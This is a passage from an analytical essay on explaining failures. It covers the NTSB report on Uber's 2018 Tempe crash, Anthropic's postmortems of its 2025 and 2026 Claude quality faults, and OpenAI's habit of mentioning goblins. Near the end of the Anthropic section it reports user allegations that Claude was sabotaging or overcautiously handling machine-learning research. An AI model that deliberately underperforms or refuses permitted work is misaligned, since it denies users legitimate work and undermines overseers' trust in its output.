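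| Direction | The account separates factors that made the event more probable from those that made it less probable. | Met for the one factor named. |
| Contrast | The factor helps to explain why this happened rather than a stated alternative. | Met in comparison with people who don't have syphilis, but not with others who do. |
| Intervention | Changing the factor, and nothing else, would change how often such events occur. | Met. |
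| Difference in this case | Without the factor, this particular event would not have happened. | Met, because paresis has no other cause. |
| Sufficiency | The factor was a needed part of a set of conditions that guaranteed the event. | Unknown. |

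## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a probable cause and a list of contributing factors

Accident investigators regularly explain events that were improbable beforehand. One of their best-documented cases involving AI is the first known death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber's cars had by then driven this test route about 50,000 times.

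The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent others. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its investigators first ruled out the operator's training, drugs, fatigue and the mechanical condition of the car as factors in the crash. Nobody had tested the operator for drugs, however, and the finding that they played no part relied on a police officer's examination at the scene.

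### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software tracked her from then on but kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
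| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted they would stay still. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions. As a result, it never put together the series of positions that would have shown Herzberg crossing the road.

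The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted Herzberg's path from her speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about why. In one passage it attributes the misclassification to the lack of a crosswalk, but in another it treats recognising a pedestrian and predicting that she will jaywalk as separate problems.

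The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

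Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The car could already not avoid a collision within Uber's limits on braking, so it would have sounded the alert a second earlier but still not braked hard. Letting the software brake to soften an impact would have helped more, but Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests immediate braking within that limit would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber changed all three settings after the crash. An investigator who tested them one at a time could easily have concluded that none of them mattered much.

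The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. Investigators established that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

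### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone was distracting her. It also listed five contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works
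- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests

The NTSB considered all of Uber's failings to be consequences of an inadequate safety culture.

A "probable cause" in this sense need not have made the crash probable. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without a crash. Herzberg's crossing the road explains why the car hit someone on its second lap rather than its first, but the operator's inattention is a much better explanation of why it hit her when Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers without hitting them.

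There is strong evidence that an attentive operator would have prevented this crash, but much less evidence about how much inattention raised the risk in general. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, but managers usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible violation. Nobody knows how many other operators used their phones without incident, so nobody can calculate a risk ratio.

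Even the base rate is very uncertain. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million. The observed rate is also likely too high, since the only reason to single out this route is that it had a crash.

### How much each contributing factor mattered

The best figures concern Uber's risk assessment, in particular its decision to test without the Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's speed and direction. With the braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Taken literally, these results mean the braking would have cut the probability of a collision from near certainty to 15%, an attributable fraction of about 85%.

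The 85% shouldn't be taken literally as a probability, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possibilities, not according to how likely each one was. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. Still, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, the Volvo either avoided hitting it or slowed considerably. The braking would very probably have helped. But the 85% applies only to situations where the software and the operator had already failed, so it is little help in judging how much riskier an ordinary trip became without the braking.

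In Uber's own simulation, a later version of its software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This is weaker evidence about the software's general safety, because Uber had revised it with this crash in mind.

The NTSB found that Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the videos, and it found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had mainly recorded unusual events, but might have noticed Herzberg and would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television. The NTSB doesn't compare phone use or late takeovers before and after the change, which could have indicated how much it mattered.

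Research on people monitoring machines has found that they miss more failures when failures are rare, so a better driving system may have a less attentive operator. This is a good reason to think that complacency raises the risk of a crash, but the NTSB doesn't estimate by how much, and applying the research to this operator is an inference. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, which gave her plenty of time to become complacent. To show that she did, investigators would have needed to compare her attention on early and late trips.

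The crash could not have happened if Herzberg had not been crossing the road, but the role of her impairment is less certain. A blood test found a high level of methamphetamine, and the NTSB found that her behaviour was "possibly due to" the effects of drugs, but it left out this qualification in its statement of the causes. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added that about 40% of fatally injured pedestrians are under the influence of alcohol and that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections. These figures cover only deaths, so they don't show that either condition raises the risk. The NTSB also noted that brick paving on the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the road. The city replaced the paving with rocks after the crash, but the NTSB did not list it as a contributing factor.

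Of the contributing factors, Arizona's limited oversight has the weakest support. The state required no application from companies that kept a person in the car, whereas California reviewed such companies' plans before issuing permits. The NTSB showed that Arizona's oversight was minimal, but not that stricter oversight would have changed anything Uber did. It acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules made testing safer.

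The claim about safety culture is also hard to assess. Uber's test programme had no safety department and no formal safety plan, which makes it plausible that nobody was checking the videos. But the NTSB also cited the fact that Uber rarely carried out its own drug tests. This is evidence about the company, but it doesn't help explain the crash, because the NTSB had ruled out drugs as a factor in the operator's behaviour.

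### Rival views of how accidents happen

Many organisations investigate failures by looking for a root cause. In one popular method, which Toyota made famous, investigators keep asking why until they reach something fundamental. The car hit Herzberg because the operator wasn't watching the road, and she wasn't watching because she was looking at her phone. She could do that because nobody checked the videos, and nobody checked them because Uber had no safety department. An investigator who began with the software would instead reach the decision to discard an object's history whenever its classification changed. Both chains are reasonable, and both could continue. Where investigators stop depends partly on what they can change. Safety culture is the nearest thing to a root cause in the NTSB's account, but the NTSB mentions it only in connection with the contributing factors. Its probable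 cause is close to the proximate cause.

The psychologist James Reason developed a different model in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. In his model, an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, like slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures by people on the spot, such as looking at a phone. Others are latent conditions, such as the disabled braking, which may exist for months before causing harm.

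This fits Tempe well and helps explain why such crashes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misjudges 1 in 100 people who cross in front of the car, the operator is looking away a third of the time, and emergency braking fails in 15% of cases. If these events are independent, 1 crossing in 2,000 ends in a collision. Disabling emergency braking raises the rate to 1 in 300, which is almost seven times as high, but collisions are still rare.

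The layers in Tempe were probably not independent, though. Operators tend to pay less attention as the software improves. Uber also weakened several defences itself by removing the second operator while relying on the remaining one to handle emergencies. Reason recognised that management decisions can make holes in many layers, but the image of separate slices makes this easy to forget.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and there is little time to intervene once something goes wrong. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. Uber had a small version of this problem when it switched off the Volvo's braking system because it interfered with another safety system. But Perrow was mainly concerned with unforeseen interactions,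 and the Tempe crash involved few of them. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and after the crash its engineers solved the radar problem by changing a frequency. The crash seems to have been much easier to prevent than the ones Perrow had in mind.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that an accident can happen without any part breaking, because nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits. Investigators using her approach map everyone and everything with some control over the system, from the software to the regulators, and ask what each was responsible for and what information it received. In Tempe, Uber's driving system reported no faults during the trip, and the software worked as designed. It left emergencies to the operator but didn't warn her when one began. Her managers relied on a ban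 on phones but rarely checked whether she obeyed it, and Arizona left safety largely to the company.

Leveson's approach probably best explains how the failures in Tempe were connected, and researchers have since proposed similar frameworks for AI agents. The weakness of her approach is that it includes no comparison with organisations that haven't had accidents. A careful investigator could find missing controls in almost any organisation that has had one, and perhaps just as many in those that haven't.

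Richard Cook, a doctor who studied safety in medicine, rejected the search for a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), he argued that complex systems always contain faults and usually work anyway, so a catastrophe requires several faults at once. Each is necessary, but they are sufficient only together, much like Mackie's INUS conditions. He thought that naming one of them as the root cause reflects a social need to blame something specific. The Tempe crash supports his claim that several faults are required, since it needed at least the software's error, an inattentive operator and the absence of the Volvo's braking, but it doesn't follow that every factor deserves the same attention.

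### Deciding what to fix first

A list of contributing factors without weights doesn't show an engineer with a limited budget what to fix first. Dividing up the responsibility for this one crash wouldn't help, because an attentive operator, the Volvo's braking or Uber's later software would each probably have prevented it. Each could therefore be given nearly all the credit. The engineer needs to know how many future crashes each repair would prevent, and at what cost.

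The number of collisions that emergency braking prevents depends on the other safeguards. In the illustration above, it prevents about 28 in every 10,000 crossings, but it would prevent only about 3 if operators looked away a thirtieth of the time instead of a third. A weight calculated for the braking under one set of conditions could therefore be badly wrong under another, and the weights would have to change after each repair.

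The NTSB did set priorities in its recommendations, but not by the strength of its evidence. Five of the six were about government oversight, whose effect on the crash was the most speculative, and in the sixth it asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. None was addressed to operators, even though an operator's inattention was the probable cause. The focus on oversight was sensible because dozens of other companies were testing self-driving cars, and regulation could reach all of them. Uber had already switched the Volvo's braking back on, returned to two people per car and installed cameras that detected when the driver looked away by the time the NTSB published its report.

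### How hindsight inflates the factors

Knowing the outcome is also a problem for investigators. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how probable four outcomes had been. He did not tell one group what had happened, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred.

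| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate after hearing that this was the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every outcome seemed considerably more probable to people who thought it had happened. When Fischhoff asked other participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still gave it too high a probability. They also overestimated how probable it had seemed to people who did not know the outcome.

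Fischhoff's participants also rated how relevant each fact in the description was, and these ratings changed with the outcome they had heard. This is especially worrying for lists of contributing factors, because after a crash an investigator may overestimate both how probable it was under the existing conditions and how much each condition contributed. Expertise offers little protection against the effect of knowing the outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in two versions of medical cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. They rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

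Landsberg wrote that the sequence of events in Tempe was "predictable except for the exact time and place", which may be hindsight. He was right in the sense that enough trips with weak safeguards would probably have led to a serious crash eventually. But about 50,000 trips on this route ended without one, and nobody examined a sample of them to find out how often an operator was looking down, or how often the software misclassified a pedestrian who got across safely.

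Records made before the accident can partly correct for hindsight bias. Uber's training used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians and taught operators to look out for jaywalkers, and its managers had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones. The NTSB's conclusion that Uber should have anticipated jaywalkers and operators using their phones therefore doesn't depend on knowing about the crash. The NTSB's judgement that Uber's safety culture was inadequate is more vulnerable to hindsight bias, because the same company might have seemed acceptable, or just a bit disorganised, if Herzberg had crossed a minute later.

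### More recent investigations

The NTSB has explained crashes in almost the same way in the automated driving investigations it has completed since. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB again named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, this time due to alcohol and distraction. It listed her speeding and Ford's design as contributing factors.

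The NTSB's reasoning is slightly more probabilistic in two places. It describes the driver's impairment, disengagement and speeding as "potentially interacting factors". It also concludes that if the car had been traveling at 45 mph instead of 72, its safety systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the severity of the crash, but it doesn't estimate how much more likely.

Driverless cars will be a harder test of this form of explanation, because there is no driver whose failure could be the probable cause. The NTSB is investigating several incidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis. Its report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes one in which a car travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB is also investigating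 Waymo cars in Austin that passed school buses while children were boarding or getting off, which is illegal in Texas. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports more than 20 such incidents in one school year. The NTSB has so far issued only preliminary reports, without a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report on the buses to take 12 to 24 months.

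*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident that might be explained in the same way as the Tempe crash. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB could name this answer as the probable cause, much as it did the Tempe operator's inattention, and list Waymo's reliance on remote staff as a contributing factor. But five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, so investigators might also ask whether something about the road or the bus made the mistake more likely.

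Unlike the Tempe crash, the school bus incidents involve a repeated failure and an attempt to repair it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The following November, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 of the company's vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). An entry in The Machine Record, an online registry, cites NHTSA as saying that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the new software. The update evidently did not remove every cause of the problem, but it may still have made each encounter with a school bus safer. To find out, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the change.

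## Anthropic's 2025 service faults: failures that looked random and had exact conditions

A company that runs an AI service handles every request itself, so in principle it can make the comparisons that were missing in Tempe. Yet Anthropic took more than a month to explain why some Claude users began getting worse answers in August 2025 while others noticed nothing wrong. From the outside, the bad answers looked like normal variation in a system that picks its words at random. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes them to three separate software faults, each of which made answers worse only under particular conditions.

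Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through two cloud services, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Users normally can't see which chips or servers handled a request. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are models in the Claude family.

| Fault | Condition | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | An ordinary request reached a server meant for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the repair began | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
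| Stray characters | The request reached a misconfigured TPU server | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) | Not published |
| Lost tokens | TPU servers, with certain batch sizes and model configurations | Haiku 3.5, perhaps also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Not published |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

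A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 with a window of a million tokens and had set up separate servers for it. A routing error sent some ordinary requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why servers configured for long requests did worse on short ones.

On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 16% two days later. On Bedrock it never exceeded 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

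About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many more because the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages were likely to go to the server that had answered the earlier request.

Stickiness can greatly change how misrouted messages are spread among users. Suppose that 1,000 users each send 100 messages, and 800 of those 100,000 messages (0.8%) are misrouted. If the system routes every message independently, about 552 users will have at least one misrouted message, but almost nobody will have more than four. If each user stays on one server, 8 users will have all 100 of their messages misrouted and the other 992 will have none. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes.

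### Stray characters and lost tokens

The second fault occurred because Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its own service. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared in that context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

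The third fault was in how the software chose the next token. Once the model has given every possible token a probability, the software discards the least probable ones, typically keeping just enough of the others for their probabilities to add up to 0.99 or 0.999. It then draws one of those at random. To do this it has to find the most probable tokens, which is complicated because the calculation is spread over many chips. Anthropic describes how this went wrong:

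1. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token dropped out altogether.
2. In December 2024, engineers noticed this happening at temperature zero, a setting at which the model is supposed to pick the most probable token every time. They added a workaround.
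3. In late August 2025, they deployed new code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause.
4. The workaround had also been hiding an error in a different operation, a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens. Engineers expected this search to be slightly inaccurate about the least probable tokens, which would hardly matter. At certain batch sizes, meaning the number of requests the chips process together, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

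Losing that token can change an answer completely. If the correct next token has a probability of 95% and a wrong one has 2%, removing the correct token raises the wrong one's probability to 40%.

Anthropic confirmed this third fault on Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, its evidence was complaints that fitted the fault. On Sonnet 4, its engineers could not reproduce the problem but removed the new code anyway. The compiler error was also what Reason would call a latent condition, because it did no noticeable damage until engineers removed the workaround.

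### Why the reports conflicted and the tests missed the faults

Each fault produced different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms. Users who compared their experiences were often describing different faults, or comparing a session that stayed on a faulty server with one that never used it. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

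The complaints had other explanations too. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that frustration with inconsistent behaviour rose by 6.1 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1, but users were also angry about usage limits. Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August, the day the misrouting began, so comparing posts from before and after that date can't separate the fault's effects from reactions to the new model. The programmer Willison observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded.

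Anthropic expanded its explanation in stages. In its first notice, which Willison quotes, it attributed 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4.1 to one software rollout. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, described two more bugs on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September. Anthropic published the full report on 17 September. If the investigation had stopped after identifying the first rollout, it would have correctly explained some of the failures but missed the rest.

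Anthropic's standard tests had little chance of detecting the misrouting in its early weeks. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average score on a test can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer is wrong. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which makes the drop even smaller. By comparison, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only the computing resources available during a coding test moved the score by 6 points. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests and said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

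### What happens when requests are split by server

Suppose that every misrouted request got a worse answer. In early August, the probability of this failure would have been 0.8% among all Sonnet 4 requests, 100% among those that reached the wrong servers, and zero among the rest. In the worst hour on 31 August, the overall probability would have been 16%, with the other two unchanged. The load-balancing change therefore explains why the failure rate rose twentyfold, but a particular request failed because it reached the wrong server.

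Real differences are rarely so clear, because models also make mistakes on healthy servers. Suppose the probability of a bad answer is 5% on the right server and 50% on the wrong one (Anthropic published neither figure). Misrouting 0.8% of requests then raises the overall rate only from 5% to 5.36%. By the usual statistical standards, a tester comparing the healthy service with the faulty one would need about 60,000 requests to each to be reasonably sure of detecting that difference. A tester who knew which server had handled each request would need only about 20 requests from each kind of server.

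That advantage exists only if someone thought to record which server handled each request, and only for people who can see the record. Outsiders have to work from the model's answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that third parties leave most commercial model services unmonitored because the usual methods of detecting changes are so expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheaper method, which looks for inputs whose answers shift sharply when the model changes even slightly, and tests it on 131 endpoints (connections through which customers use a model). Methods like this should work well when a company changes a model for everyone, but they are less suited to a fault on a few servers. In early August, there was a 45% chance that none of 100 independently routed requests would reach the wrong servers.

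### When to stop splitting

The requests can always be divided in another way, and Salmon would continue until no further division changed the probability of failure. Investigators can seldom tell when they have reached that point. Anthropic's engineers thought they had reached it when they found the mismatch in precision, and acting on that belief exposed the deeper error.

Finer groups also contain fewer cases. Sixteen yes-or-no conditions divide a million requests into 65,536 groups of about 15 each, and some of those groups will have high failure rates by chance. An investigator who finds such a group should check whether the high rate also appears in new requests before treating it as real.

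Whether the compiler error appeared depended on the batch size, on which operations ran before and after the approximate search, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers could have kept dividing the failures by such conditions for a long time. Instead, Anthropic replaced that search with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use. This was probably the right place to stop, because the other conditions caused errors only through the approximate search. But explaining why one particular request had failed would still have required knowing the batch size at that moment.

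### Chance in the sampling and chance from missing knowledge

Batch size can change a model's answer even when nothing is broken. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates this with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which should have removed all randomness, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

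The answers differed because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depended on the batch size, which depended on how many other requests the server was handling. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. When the company rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. "New York City" had seemed to have a 0.8% chance only because the observer didn't know what else the server was doing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can also change answers, especially in models that reason at length.

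In ordinary use the temperature is above zero, so the software draws tokens at random, using numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that when two separate set-ups ran the same model with the same seed, over 98% of their tokens matched. Someone who knew the seed, the hardware and the batch size could therefore predict nearly everything the model would write. Railton's strict standard allows explanations by chance only when a process is truly random, so it rules them out even for token sampling.

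Investigators still have good reason to treat the seed differently from the server. A seed that produces a mistake on one prompt is generally no more likely than any other to produce one on the next, so choosing seeds differently would not change the failure rate. A bad server raises the failure rate across thousands of unrelated prompts, and engineers can repair it. Grouping runs by seed separates failures from successes only because each group contains a single run. Investigators can instead hold the server, hardware and batch size fixed, repeat the request with many seeds, and attribute the remaining failure rate to sampling.

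The two kinds of chance can also combine in one failure. The misconfiguration behind the stray characters gave a Thai word a high probability in an English answer, and random sampling determined whether the word appeared.

Fixing the seed also makes small faults easier to find, because it removes most of the harmless variation. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by making the software choose uniformly at random among the model's 2 or 32 most likely tokens 1% of the time. Their method detected both faults in a small Llama model. In a larger Qwen model running on a mixture of chips, the basic version missed the top-2 fault, because harmless differences between the chips caused mismatches of a similar size. The method also requires a trusted copy of the model, so Anthropic could use it on Claude but its customers could not.

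### Conditions that interacted in 2026

Anthropic received more complaints in the spring of 2026, mainly about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published that April, again names three causes. One was a deliberate reduction in how long Claude reasoned by default, and the other two caused problems only in combination with something else.

Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it took each step. From 26 March, when a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost its current reasoning as well. Claude seemed forgetful to users and repeated itself, perhaps long after the break that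 had triggered the fault. The fault would not have appeared if someone had tried the same prompt in a fresh session.

The successful tests also depended on hidden conditions. Anthropic was running an unrelated internal experiment on message queuing and had separately changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning. Together, these made the fault hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm it.

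The last cause was an instruction telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, usually, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from Claude Code's instructions to measure the effect of each. In one test, this line caused a 3% drop. Anthropic says the line reduced quality in combination with other changes to the instructions. The 3% therefore depends on the rest of the instructions at the time, and the same line might have been harmless in an earlier version.

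A smaller incident that January also depended on two parts of the system. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), mismatched configurations on some servers led the load balancer to overload part of the fleet, causing about two hours of errors.

The latest complaints may instead come from how Anthropic trained the model. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, describes complaints that November from users who believed Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade such answers when it serves the model. The spokesperson said it had, however, limited some AI research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2, including work on kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. If training is responsible, the problem should appear on every server,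 so comparing servers will not reveal it.

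## ChatGPT's goblins: a risk factor found by where the behaviour was concentrated

Models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers that had nothing to do with them, and the company traced the fault to training. The fault was harmless, but few oddities in a model's behaviour have such a complete causal explanation. Most of that explanation comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

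OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave only these relative changes, which don't show how common the words were.

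OpenAI was not especially alarmed until mentions of goblins rose more sharply with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, some users complained of seeing the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again, this time looking at where the mentions were concentrated.

### Two thirds of the goblins in a fortieth of the responses

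ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a set of written instructions to their conversations. The "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. These two shares are enough to recover a ratio, as with impossible tasks and deleted files:

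(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78.

This compares mentions per response, not the probability that a response mentions goblins, so a response with five mentions may count five times. If Nerdy responses that mentioned goblins did so three times on average, and other responses that mentioned them did so only once, a Nerdy response would be about 26 times as likely as another response to mention goblins.

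The count also includes goblins that users asked about. If half of the mentions outside Nerdy were answers to questions about fantasy games, and hardly any of the mentions within Nerdy were, the ratio for unwanted goblins would be about 156. The figure of 78 is therefore rough, but the association is strong under any of these assumptions.

OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, considers this argument reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture could still have supplied the vocabulary. The pattern may also be confounded, since people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about goblins more.

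The changes over time make confounding a less likely explanation. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. (OpenAI never made a GPT-5.3 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), so GPT-5.2 was the natural comparison.)

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
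| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

Users of the Nerdy personality presumably liked goblins just as much when they were using GPT-5.2, so their tastes can't easily explain a fortyfold rise. If the instructions stayed the same, they can't explain it alone either. The increase was also larger in the more playful personalities, which suggests that something in training was encouraging a playful style.

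People outside OpenAI couldn't break down the responses by personality, and some of them tested for the habit under conditions where it didn't show up. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI published its explanation, reported the results of asking five GPT models simple questions, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The post presented this as evidence against the theory that the habit came from training on human feedback.

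But ChatGPT's habit was using goblins as metaphors, and these questions gave it little reason to use one. A habit that appears in only 1% of answers would also probably not show up in ten attempts.

### From the personality to a reward

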